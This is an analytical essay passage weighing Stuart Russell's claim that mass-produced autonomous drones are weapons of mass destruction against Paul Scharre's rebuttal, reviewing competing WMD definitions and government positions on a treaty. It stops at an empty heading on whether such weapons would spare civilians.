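The Future of Life Institute words the mass-destruction claim more cautiously than Russell does. The front page ends a list of security threats with "even the potential for weapons of mass destruction". In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, the institute lists the claim fifth among seven risks and says that one person could "theoretically" activate hundreds or even thousands of slaughterbots, which has led "some" to classify them as weapons of mass destruction. Its reasoning depends on its own definition, which makes the key feature of such a weapon that a single person can use it to kill many people directly. This definition sets no minimum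 number of deaths, so a large truck bomb would qualify.

Russell has continued to use the larger numbers. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Gives Invited Talk to Netherlands Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2019) reports that he calls autonomous weapons "the New Weapons of Mass Destruction". In December 2021 he devoted one of his Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, to AI in warfare. According to Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, he told The Guardian beforehand that a truckload of a million weapons could "wipe out a whole city".

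### Did the films change opinion?

Nobody appears to have measured whether either film changed what people think. Jones reported in December 2021 that more than 10 million people had watched the sequel on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter within its first few weeks, and hoped this would help influence the delegates in Geneva. To measure a film's persuasive effect rather than just its reach, researchers would have to compare viewers with similar people who had not seen it, or question the same people before and after they watched it.

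Opinion polls also cannot show whether the films increased support for a ban. In 2022 Russell cited a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries supported one. Before the November 2026 conference, the institute polled about 2,000 adults each in Britain, France and Germany and found that 87% to 94% supported a treaty. The two polls covered different countries and asked about different things, so the higher figures do not show that support rose. Even if it did, several years of news about drones in Ukraine and elsewhere would be at least as plausible a cause as the films.

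The institute released its latest film, the documentary *Will We Let AI Kill People?*, for free on 6 October 2026. It follows the people trying to negotiate a treaty.

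## Paul Scharre's rebuttal and the reply to it

Paul Scharre published the most direct challenge to Russell's argument in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, a month after *Slaughterbots* came out. Russell and three colleagues replied in January 2018, and Scharre answered them in February. The two sides agreed on most of the technology but disagreed about what governments, terrorists and the public would do with it.

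Scharre fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger, and from 2009 to 2012 he led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to TIME, he left the Defense Department in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on military affairs. He expected drone swarms to come. His guide to defeating them, *Counter-Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), appeared two weeks before he and Russell spoke at the same session in Geneva.

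Another former soldier had attacked the campaign before Scharre. In 2015 Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the open letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark (2015) reported this in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, when he published a response with Russell and Walsh. But the letter had left out the mass-destruction argument, which Scharre challenged directly.

### What Scharre accepted

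In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre wrote that the film worked very well as propaganda but "fails miserably" as a substantive argument for a ban. He called it "very much science fiction", much as the Russian ambassador had done in Geneva, but he did not dispute the engineering. Islamic State had already attacked Iraqi troops with small commercial drones carrying explosives, and he thought a drone with face-recognition software could in theory seek out and kill a particular person. The components already existed, though nobody had yet combined them as the film did.

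Scharre also thought that nothing could keep this technology from terrorists. They use cars to run down crowds, and the tools for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon were "already too ubiquitous to stop". He recommended better defences against drones and better surveillance of likely attackers.

Scharre rejected the step from a few crude drones to mass destruction. He thought the film needed four assumptions to make that step: that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would be unable to keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists would be capable of large coordinated attacks. Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University who sides with Scharre, reprints these assumptions in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). Scharre judged them "questionable, at best,"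 and in some cases "completely fanciful".

Russell wrote the reply with Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn, who then worked for the Future of Life Institute. The institute had paid for the film and all four had ties to it, so they were defending their own work. They said that they and many other experts still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Scharre's article and Russell's statements elsewhere show how the two sides differ on each of the four assumptions.

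### Would governments mass-produce them?

Scharre saw no evidence that any government planned to mass-produce small drones to kill civilians. For *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, he had looked at what the United States, Russia and China were developing, and most of it was for fighting other armed forces. Strategists call such weapons "counterforce", as opposed to "countervalue" weapons, which threaten cities and their people. He did not think anyone could easily turn the counterforce weapons on civilians in large numbers.

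White House officials offered a similar assurance, and Russell answered that mass production would put the weapons on the arms market anyway. His answer also works against Scharre. Scharre says the film assumes that governments will make the drones in huge numbers and will intend them for mass killing, but Russell's argument requires only that governments make them in huge numbers.

Russell's argument does require weapons that work against civilians, and not all autonomous weapons do. A missile that homes in on a warship's radar is no use against a crowd. A small anti-personnel drone already attacks people, and only its target description, which someone can change, directs it at soldiers rather than civilians. Scharre was therefore right about most of the weapons he had studied, but his point does not apply to the kind that Russell worries about.

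Reasoning cannot settle whether states will buy that kind in very large numbers. In 2020 a critic in the discussion under *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be building its drones, although campaigners kept calling them cheap and feasible. But three years is a short time in arms procurement, and governments have since become keener on cheap autonomous weapons in general. In August 2023 the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, promised autonomous systems "in all domains" that would be inexpensive and "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* welcomes her plan and describes "slaughterbots" videos as an attempt to inflame the public.

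Her announcement fits both men's views. Scharre could note that the systems were for use against a rival's armed forces, and Russell could note that a government had set out to produce autonomous weapons cheaply and in quantity even though it had no wish to kill civilians. In an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Choussat (2026) argues along Russell's lines that states will develop miniature autonomous weapons because they are racing each other, and that terrorists could then obtain them.

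### Is there no defence?

Television commentators in the film cry that people cannot defend themselves. Scharre called this claim farce. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones, and he thought "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. Because wire is cheap, he expected the costs to favour defenders of fixed places. He concluded that a weapon that a net can stop is not a weapon of mass destruction.

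This conclusion does not follow. Gas masks protect against chlorine and vaccines protect against smallpox, yet chemical and biological weapons are standard examples of weapons of mass destruction. They can kill huge numbers of people because most people are unprotected when the attack comes. The danger from drones likewise depends on how many people are protected at that moment, rather than on whether protection exists. Chicken wire over a window, for example, does not protect people who are outdoors.

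Scharre did consider how the public would behave. He thought few people would put up with nets for the sake of occasional small attacks, just as few wear body armour in case of a mass shooting. But if an enemy country built hundreds of thousands of drones that could wipe out a city, he expected "a run on chicken wire". That prediction is sensible if everyone knows about the arsenal, but less reassuring if the stockpile stays secret until its first use. The cost comparison is also incomplete, since a defender may have to protect a whole country while the attacker needs to reach only one city.

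Still, Scharre is more convincing about the film itself, because defences against small drones do exist. But to refute Russell's broader argument, he would have to show that defences could stop nearly all the drones in a very large attack, since a million drones could kill thousands of people even if most of them failed.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, is closer to Russell on this. In a response to the film published in Lawfare, he wrote that the weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce and that "our ability to defend ourselves" against the threat it shows was limited. His view on mass production came from what he called simple estimation, not from a working weapon. He feared that autonomous weapons were inevitable, so instead of relying on a ban, he wanted governments to fund research on defences and plan for malicious swarms in places full of civilians.

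Marks puts more trust in technology and deterrence. He expects killer drones to lead to countermeasures, as missiles led to anti-missile systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. He also suggests that fear of retaliation might restrain their use, as it has with hydrogen bombs. Deterrence could work between governments that know about each other's arsenals, but it would work poorly against an attacker nobody can identify. Both the film and Russell stress how hard it would be to find out who launched the drones.

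### Could terrorists get hold of them?

Scharre pointed out that governments do not give terrorists grenades, rocket launchers or machine guns, and he saw no reason why they would be less careful with micro-drones. Weapons do spread in war zones, but anti-tank missiles were common in Syria without being common in New York. He thought terrorists used aircraft and lorries in Western countries precisely because military weapons are hard to smuggle in.

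This is consistent with his statement that nothing can keep the technology from terrorists, because the two claims concern different quantities. A small group can improvise a few crude drones from products anyone can buy, but an attack on the scale Russell describes needs thousands of identical, reliable weapons, which would have to come from a factory.

Russell usually cites the Kalashnikov, a cheap, mass-produced weapon that armies did not keep to themselves, as evidence that such weapons would spread. But those rifles spread over decades and belong to a very large number of people. A small group would have to gather a huge number of drones in one place to commit mass murder with them, and no terrorist group has done that with rifles. But such a group would have had little reason to try, since it could not have fired them all. If autonomy removes that limit, a large stockpile becomes worth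 having, and the history of rifles is a poor guide to how hard people would try to acquire one.

Readers of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* argued about the same point. One saw no reason why anyone would ever be able to buy swarms of killer drones on Amazon. Another replied that bombs are standardised and mass-produced even though nobody can order them online, and that terrorists would smuggle drones the way they smuggle guns and munitions. Terrorists could get some drones this way, but smugglers would have to move far more drones than the munitions they usually carry, and each extra shipment would give the police another chance to notice.

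American officials have been more concerned than Scharre was in 2017. The US National Security Commission on AI named reducing the risk of proliferation as a key priority for military AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped*. This suggests that ordinary weapons controls may not be enough, though it is not evidence that terrorists could obtain thousands of drones.

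Scharre's reasoning is stronger for a well-policed country at peace, while Russell's is stronger for countries at war, where stockpiles change hands, and for groups backed by a government. A government sponsor could supply many weapons at once, sparing the group most of the difficulties Scharre describes.

### Could they launch thousands at once?

In one scene of the film, two men release about 50 drones from a van. Scharre found this fairly realistic, and he agreed with Russell that autonomy could let a few people carry out a larger attack than they otherwise could. But he found the film's death toll of 8,300 absurd, and wrote that the film imagined superweapons in the hands of supervillains. If each van carried 50 drones and every drone killed somebody, that many deaths would take 166 vans. Terrorist groups do sometimes attack several places at once, but usually fewer than ten.

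This is a strong objection to the attack scenario in the film. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but people still have to obtain the drones and get them to each place, and on that scale the group would look more like an army than a terrorist cell. Each additional person might talk or get caught.

Scharre's fourth objection is weaker as an objection to Russell, because it assumes that a typical attack uses 50 drones. Russell says that the number depends on supply, so the same two men could release far more if they had them. The number of places attacked is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. On 11 September 2001 the hijackers took only four aircraft and killed almost 3,000 people. The fourth objection therefore depends heavily on the third, because terrorists who could get thousands of drones might not need 166 vans to launch them.

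An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, treated thousands or millions of tiny drones as a possible terrorist weapon. It does little to settle the matter, because its case for the danger relies on the film and on a statement by Tegmark, who helped write the reply to Scharre.

Another limitation of Scharre's third and fourth objections is that they apply only to terrorists, and the film never reveals who carried out its attacks. A government would not have to smuggle weapons past its own authorities, and it already has people who can organise large operations. Governments also commit several of the acts Russell fears most, such as killing an ethnic group or everyone likely to resist an occupation. Only Scharre's first two objections apply to governments, namely that states are not planning such attacks and that defences would blunt them. Those defences would do little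 to protect people whose own government controlled them.

### What a ban could do about it

Scharre thought a ban would not solve the problem the film presents, because it would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons. He also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, since campaigners often object to autonomous weapons as indiscriminate and these drones pick out their victims precisely. Russell and his co-authors replied that the historical record contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. They called it "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

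The two sides were partly talking about different weapons. Russell wants to prevent mass production, and his case does not rest on small numbers of home-made weapons. No treaty could stop someone from modifying a hobby drone. Scharre's reasoning gives some support to Russell's aim. If terrorists can improvise only a few drones and would need a military supplier for thousands, then reducing the number that armies own would leave fewer to steal or sell. Scharre could answer that armies already guard their weapons well enough, in which case a treaty would add little protection against terrorists.

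Whether a ban would cover the film's drones, which he doubts, depends on how states write it. A ban on indiscriminate weapons might well miss them, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross later proposed and the film's sequel endorsed, would cover them. Marks objects to treaties more generally, because he thinks they are "only of use among the honorable". By that standard the treaties against chemical weapons would be useless too, although he mentions that they ban the use of such weapons on the battlefield and then points out that Syria's government broke the rule. Breaches show that a ban is imperfect, but to show that it is useless, one would have to compare them with what would have happened without it.

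### Scharre's prediction

Scharre (2018) began *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* with two attacks from the previous few weeks, one by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and the other by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted that armed groups would carry out more attacks of this kind, on a larger scale and with more autonomous drones, which would eventually cooperate as swarms. But he did not think such groups were likely to gain enough weapons, or capable enough ones, for the drones to reasonably be called weapons of mass destruction.

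Neither of his examples involved an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. People steered the boats, and the drones in Syria used satellite navigation to reach a preselected location, according to War on the Rocks. The attacks showed that armed groups could launch several craft together, but the autonomy was still a prediction.

Scharre's forecast is better than most in this debate because later events could show it to be wrong. An armed group killing thousands of people in an attack with autonomous drones would do so, but no such attack has happened so far. However, he set no date and did not say how many deaths would make a drone attack one of mass destruction, so an attack that killed several hundred people would let both sides claim they were right. Russell's claim is even harder to test, since something that "can become" a weapon of mass destruction may take any length of time to do so.

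The deadly autonomous attacks since then have been small and took place in a war between states, so they do not test the prediction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack by ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, probably the first such deaths, and a later attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

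By February 2018 the two sides' main claims no longer contradicted each other. Russell's side held that autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction, and Scharre held that armed groups are unlikely to use them that way. Aguirre later narrowed the first claim further, writing in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that "some classes" of lethal autonomous weapons qualify as weapons of mass destruction.

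Scharre opened his rejoinder, which CNAS published on its website, by thanking Russell's side for a thorough, point-by-point reply. He explained their continuing disagreement by saying that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree sharply about what will result. He attributed such disagreements to sociology, politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as much as to science and engineering.

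Scharre's summary is a fair account of the dispute about terrorists. He trusts governments to guard their arsenals and expects the public to protect itself once the danger is obvious, while Russell expects the arms trade to spread whatever factories produce. But Russell also trusts institutions to some extent, because he thinks governments could agree on a ban and largely keep to it. Scharre doubts that a ban would solve the problem. Engineering also matters more than Scharre's summary suggests. In 2018 nobody had shown that a palm-sized drone could find a person in a city by itself, and if nobody could build one, the argument would end however institutions behaved. When Scharre spoke about his book that May, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018) described the technology for a drone that could find and attack an enemy without permission as not there yet, but coming very soon.

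After the exchange, Scharre and Russell worked on a compromise proposal in 2019, and the Future of Life Institute interviewed Scharre at length for its podcast in March 2020.

### What Scharre has said since

In a December 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre explained the effect of autonomy almost exactly as Russell does. He said that keeping 10,000 piloted drones in the air at the front in Ukraine takes 10,000 people, and that autonomy "totally breaks up the dynamic" because one person could launch a hundred drones and tell them what to do. An army that could control basically unlimited numbers of drones, he said, would have good reason to produce many more.

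Scharre then said that the need to manufacture the drones, transport them to the front and maintain them would still limit their numbers. Russell also names factories and vehicles as limits, so the two now differ mainly about how tight those limits are, and for whom. Scharre made another distinction that Russell usually leaves out. Ten thousand drones that each look for a target independently are much less effective than 10,000 that work together, and he expected warfare by cooperating swarms to take several decades to develop. Russell's argument does not strictly need cooperation, though an attack without it would waste many drones.

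Scharre also expected cheap drones to help weaker forces more than strong ones. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. He thought others would copy the tactic. He shared Russell's worry about repression too. Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on protesters, and he said autonomous weapons could take away people's ability to refuse. In 1989, such weapons might have kept some eastern European governments in power longer.

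Scharre still did not call drones weapons of mass destruction. He said that autonomous weapons and swarms were concerning and that countries should agree on some rules for them, but "that's not really the scary stuff". He was far more worried about AI that helps people design biological weapons, which might kill millions or even billions. This comparison explains much of his disagreement with Russell. Each additional drone can kill about one more person, while a disease can spread from a single release. Compared with a pandemic, drones seem a lesser danger even if Russell is right that an attack could kill tens of thousands.

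Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises his view as being that a total ban is unrealistic, given what armies stand to gain from the weapons. In August 2026 he discussed fully autonomous weapons and how countries could prevent the worst scenarios on CNN, according to a CNAS notice, *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), the analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers need to know how autonomous a weapon is, rather than just whether it is autonomous. For the mass-destruction argument, the most useful measure would be how many weapons one person can send to attack at once. Even in Scharre's example of a hundred drones per person, a group of ten could launch a thousand if they could get them.

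## Do small drones meet the definition of a weapon of mass destruction?

Russell and Scharre disagree partly about what "weapon of mass destruction" means. Governments do not agree either. Kallenborn (2020) reports in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that the researcher Seth Carus found 20 different definitions within the US government alone.

### The UN definition

In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to establish which weapons fell outside its remit. The definition covered atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect", according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). Carus considers this definition authoritative. Kallenborn dates it to 1946, but in that year the General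 Assembly called for the elimination of weapons "adaptable to mass destruction" without defining them.

An American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, had proposed to the commission a test based purely on scale. Time's *Armaments* reported that he wanted to include any invention that could destroy lives and property as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake does. Lindsay can hardly have meant that a weapon had to destroy both, because a plague leaves most property standing, as drones would.

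Drones with explosives are not on the 1948 list, so they could qualify only as future weapons comparable in effect to those on it. Kallenborn puts the death toll of the Nagasaki bomb at between 39,000 and 80,000. If 80% of a million drones worked, as Russell assumes, between one in 20 and one in ten of the working drones would have to kill someone to match that toll. Kallenborn said on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021 that a million drones could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but far less than the largest hydrogen bomb. Full autonomy required 50-centimetre drones in 2022, and a container of those would fall far short of the effect of an atomic bomb.

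The UN definition also allows comparison with chemical weapons, an easier standard to meet. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, but only over years of fighting. Kallenborn objects that this standard has no lower limit. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with one pellet of ricin, and a standard based on that pellet would also include handguns. His objection is rather literal, since it is more natural to compare what armies could do with full stockpiles than to compare the smallest attacks. On that reading, a million working drones would qualify, but a few dozen would not. Nobody has built an arsenal that large, so small drones are at most a possible future weapon of mass destruction under the UN definition.

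### Type, deaths and American criminal law

The Pentagon's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, quoted in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019), covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that can cause great destruction or mass casualties. It excludes whatever carries the weapon, if the two are separable. A million drones with explosives would not count. If they carried a nerve agent, the agent would count, but the drones would count only if they were inseparable from it.

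This definition is easy to apply, but Kallenborn points out that it gives no reason for grouping these four types of weapon together, and so no way to decide whether a fifth belongs with them. It even includes radiological weapons, which he thinks would cause disruption more than immediate deaths.

Defining weapons of mass destruction by the number of deaths they cause includes too much. Kallenborn notes that the airliners hijacked in 2001 would qualify, and so would a chemical plant that terrorists could blow up. Conventional bombs would also qualify, since the incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people.

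Russell's own test avoids this problem. In Issues in Science and Technology he writes that if someone can "type a command, press 'return,' and wipe out a million people", the weapon is self-evidently one of mass destruction. The Tokyo raid would not meet this test even if it had killed a million people, because it took hundreds of bombers and thousands of airmen. The test depends on how few people an attack needs as well as how many it kills, and that combination is much of what makes nuclear and biological weapons frightening.

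Russell's threshold of a million deaths is so high that the Hiroshima bomb would not meet it. He must therefore mean that meeting it is enough to make something a weapon of mass destruction, but not required. His container of a million drones would not meet it either, since he expects a fifth of them to fail. If one in four of the working drones killed one person, an attacker would need five million drones to kill a million people.

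American criminal law has by far the broadest definition. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a weapon of mass destruction includes any "destructive device". OpenJurist's *18 USC 921*, which is part of firearms law, lists explosive bombs, grenades and mines as such devices. A single drone with an explosive charge would very probably qualify, as a hand grenade does. Anyone who uses such a device unlawfully can face life imprisonment, or the death penalty if somebody dies.

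Kallenborn explained on the podcast that this breadth makes sense for terrorism, because even a small explosive can kill a head of state or release gas from a chemical plant. But the law does not support Russell's argument, since it would apply equally to a piloted drone.

### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn examined this question in detail in a study that the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published in May 2020. Russell commented on the study before publication, so their agreement is not entirely independent. Kallenborn looked at why people treat weapons of mass destruction as a separate category, rather than choosing a definition. He found three reasons: the amount of harm they do, moral objections to them, and unusual methods of harm such as disease and radiation.

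He also separates swarms from what he calls "drones en masse". Drones in a swarm pursue a shared objective and change their behaviour in response to information from one another. Drones en masse do not communicate this way, so people have to coordinate them, either live or by programming them in advance. The 103 small drones in a US test that the Pentagon announced in January 2017 formed a swarm because they made decisions collectively. The 13 drones that attacked Russian forces in Syria a year later did not form a swarm.

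Kallenborn does not always keep to this distinction. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he cites flights by the chip company Intel to show how easily swarms can grow. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. One of its flights, with 1,218 drones, seems to be the display at the 2018 Winter Olympics. His own study says that the Olympic drones followed a program without communicating and were not a true swarm.

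Russell's million drones would not have to be a swarm, because each could find and attack targets on its own. They also would not need people to coordinate them, as drones en masse do. Kallenborn's conclusion can still cover such an attack, since he says it implies that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify as a weapon of mass destruction. He also expects that drones in large numbers would need to communicate, partly to avoid accidents.

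Kallenborn thinks drone swarms could meet any threshold of harm, and gives the example of 10,000 drones armed with large bombs and missiles. But 10,000 crewed bombers would meet it too, so the example supports a special category for drone swarms only when combined with Russell's premise that adding drones does not require adding people. Kallenborn largely shares that premise, but he thinks the main limit on a swarm's size is the software that coordinates the drones, whereas Russell emphasises how many drones factories can make.

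Kallenborn thinks only some swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction on moral grounds. If people choose the targets, he sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range munition. He is concerned about armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves. Their software might mistake a rake for a rifle. Even if it recognised a rifle, the man holding it might be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. Movement makes such mistakes more dangerous. An automatic gun on the Antarctic sea ice threatens hardly anyone, he writes, but a gun on wheels could wander into a research station.

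Drones fail the third test because they kill with ordinary explosives and bullets, which do not spread disease or leave fallout. Kallenborn still concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, without explaining why meeting two of the three tests is enough.

Kallenborn does not apply the label to single drones or small groups. To decide when a swarm qualifies, he proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the power of their munitions. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) suggests a rough baseline of 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as a hand grenade, but says that a less arbitrary figure would need modelling. A grenade holds far more explosive than the three grams in Russell's example. Kallenborn also admits that a limit of 1,000 might lead an adversary to build a swarm of 999, though he would still prefer that to one of 10,000.

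Even a swarm that met the definition would not do everything a nuclear weapon does. Kallenborn expects swarms to be very effective against crowds and infantry but poor at deterring other states, because a state with good defences might not believe the threat.

### Can a weapon be both selective and indiscriminate?

Russell calls the drones "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". "Selective" fits awkwardly with the rest of the label, because people usually condemn weapons of mass destruction for killing indiscriminately. Kallenborn's moral test depends on that objection.

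The two men are partly describing different abilities. Telling fighters from civilians, as the principle of distinction requires, often depends on what people are doing and why. Russell is thinking of drones that choose victims by sex, age or ethnicity, a choice that depends more on appearance. A drone might be able to do this but not recognise a civilian. Russell's imagined attack on every male between 12 and 60 in a city would be selective but still violate the principle, since most of the victims would be civilians.

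Kallenborn likewise warns that swarms might appeal to genocidal governments because ethnic differences are often visible. However, the Future of Life Institute points out that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour.

Small drones' ability to select their targets weakens the comparison with existing weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear weapon or a contagious disease is hard to use without killing civilians, whatever the attacker intends. With accurate drones, the number of civilian deaths would depend much more on the attacker's choices. Russell therefore cannot rely on the usual moral objection that weapons of mass destruction kill indiscriminately, and has to base his use of the term on scale.

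Kallenborn can rely on that objection only while the software is poor. He calls autonomous swarms "inherently" indiscriminate in the Modern War Institute article, but concedes in the study that better technology might solve the problem. By his reasoning, a software update could turn a weapon of mass destruction into a conventional one that could kill just as many people. Russell wrote in 2022 that machines had become better at recognising targets since 2015. Scale is therefore a more lasting reason than inaccuracy to call the drones weapons of mass destruction.

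Selectivity could also make governments more willing to use the drones. Kallenborn told Russell that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the wind might blow the agents back over their own troops or into a civilian area. Accurate drones do not have this drawback, and Kallenborn feared that they might also remove it from chemical and biological weapons by delivering the agents more precisely.

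### A conventional-weapons treaty

Russell took his argument to the CCW, a treaty on conventional weapons, although the 1948 commission had written its definition to separate conventional weapons from weapons of mass destruction. He did so mostly because governments were already discussing autonomous weapons there. Their discussions had begun largely out of fear of accidental killings of civilians, a normal subject for the CCW.

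One small drone with an explosive charge is a conventional weapon under the UN and Pentagon definitions, and Kallenborn would agree. States can accept that classification and still restrict such drones because of what a million of them might do.

The forum does fit Russell's argument badly in another way, because CCW protocols mostly govern how armed forces use weapons. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons also ban producing and stockpiling them, which is closer to what Russell wants. Calling small drones weapons of mass destruction could also give governments that oppose new rules an excuse to say the subject belongs in another forum.

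### What the label would change

No treaty bans weapons of mass destruction as a class, so classifying small drones as such weapons would not by itself make them illegal. Kallenborn points to two treaties that use the term without defining it narrowly. The Outer Space Treaty restricts placing such weapons in space, and the Seabed Treaty prohibits placing them on the ocean floor. Neither would affect quadcopters carried by lorry.

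UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is more relevant, because it requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other armed groups. But it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the Council would have to extend it to drones. Kallenborn would like it to do so, and told Russell that the label is useful partly because it draws attention to such remedies.

He also hopes the label would help governments agree on limits. By his count, 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have stayed out of the landmine treaty, while all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But he says armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they could not control them. If so, the label may have had little to do with it, and armies would have less reason to give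 up a weapon they could control.

The label might also increase support for military intervention. Kallenborn cites a Washington Post poll from December 2012, in which 17% of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people, and to 70% if it lost control of those weapons. He infers that people react to chemical weapons themselves, rather than simply being misled by the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". That is reasonable, but it means the poll cannot show how people would react if a government applied the phrase to drones. Kallenborn thinks an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify intervention, while an attack by two drones on a military base during a war probably would not.

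### The case against stretching the term

Russell said on the podcast that he had met a lot of resistance to the label. Some people insist that it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and he thought they might be worried about the legal consequences of adding to the list. Others had told Kallenborn that it should apply only to nuclear weapons.

The term "weapon of mass destruction" was controversial long before anyone applied it to drones. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) describes how an obscure technical expression became a political tag "laden with moral condemnation". Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials used it for the chemical and biological weapons they accused the country of hiding. Critics argue that this made the public fear those weapons as if they were nuclear. Adding drones would make the term cover an even more varied group of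 weapons.

Calling small drones weapons of mass destruction could also weaken the stigma that the name carries. Several governments are openly developing drone swarms. If they accepted the label and kept developing them, weapons of mass destruction would become something that respectable armies buy, and chemical and biological weapons might then seem less shameful. The definition in American criminal law is already too broad. It covers a hand grenade, so a prosecutor's use of the term is a poor guide to how many people a weapon could kill.

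Kallenborn answers that the alternatives have similar faults. The term "CBRN", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, covers both an acid attack and a state's chemical arsenal, and doesn't help classify new weapons. This is a good reason to keep the term "weapon of mass destruction", but it doesn't justify applying it to drones before anyone has built them in the necessary numbers. A government could accept Russell's argument about scale, support a ban on small anti-personnel drones and still call them conventional. Most states have banned anti-personnel landmines without calling them weapons of mass destruction.

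## The other cases made by governments and humanitarian campaigners

Human Rights Watch, the Stop Killer Robots coalition and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue on humanitarian grounds that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people, much as most states have banned landmines. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose new binding rules. Neither side's case depends on how many drones a few people could launch.

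### Is existing law enough?

The United States set out the governments' case most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argues that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and places duties on states and people, not machines. In its view, the commander must judge whether an attack is lawful, so the weapon need not be able to. The United States also cites decades of use of the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system as evidence that the law allows machines to select targets.

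Israel also called existing law sufficient in 2024. It denied that the law requires "human control", which it regards as one possible way to obey the rules. Russia accepts that human control is an important limit and lists methods of achieving it, such as restricting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. However, it wants each state to choose its own methods.

The American position had barely changed by November 2026. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes a working paper in which the United States proposed five more years of expert work on non-binding rules. The United States argued that states could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it.

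These arguments show that autonomous weapons are not illegal as such, but they do not show that the present rules are good enough. When states banned landmines, they found a specific ban useful even though indiscriminate attacks were already illegal. In March 2026 the ICRC told the expert group that its text should do more than restate the law. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, the ICRC wanted the text to explain how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add measures for the particular problems these weapons raise.

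Existing law also does little about Russell's main concern, which is that someone will have the means to kill every member of an ethnic group. Such killing is already a crime everywhere, so a new rule against it would add nothing, and the rules on conducting attacks do not limit how many weapons a state may build.

### Definitions and rivals

Russia argues that restrictions are premature while states have no agreed definition. The working description that the expert group adopted in September 2026 weakens this objection. Russia's own proposal would cover only fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance". A literal reading might exclude a small drone that blows itself up beside its victim, since a flying explosive that works only once is arguably ordnance. A treaty that used this definition could fail to cover the weapons in *Slaughterbots*.

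American officials also doubt that rivals would obey new rules. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised their fear that a treaty would restrict legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that comply. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the US military academy at West Point, finds that every American statement in Geneva reflects the same concern that fixed standards of control would handicap forces facing adversaries who accept none.

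This argument also counts against a government's reliance on existing law, because unscrupulous rivals break that too. Non-binding rules would restrain them even less than a treaty. But if others ignored a restriction, the United States could drop it more easily under a voluntary code than under a treaty.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

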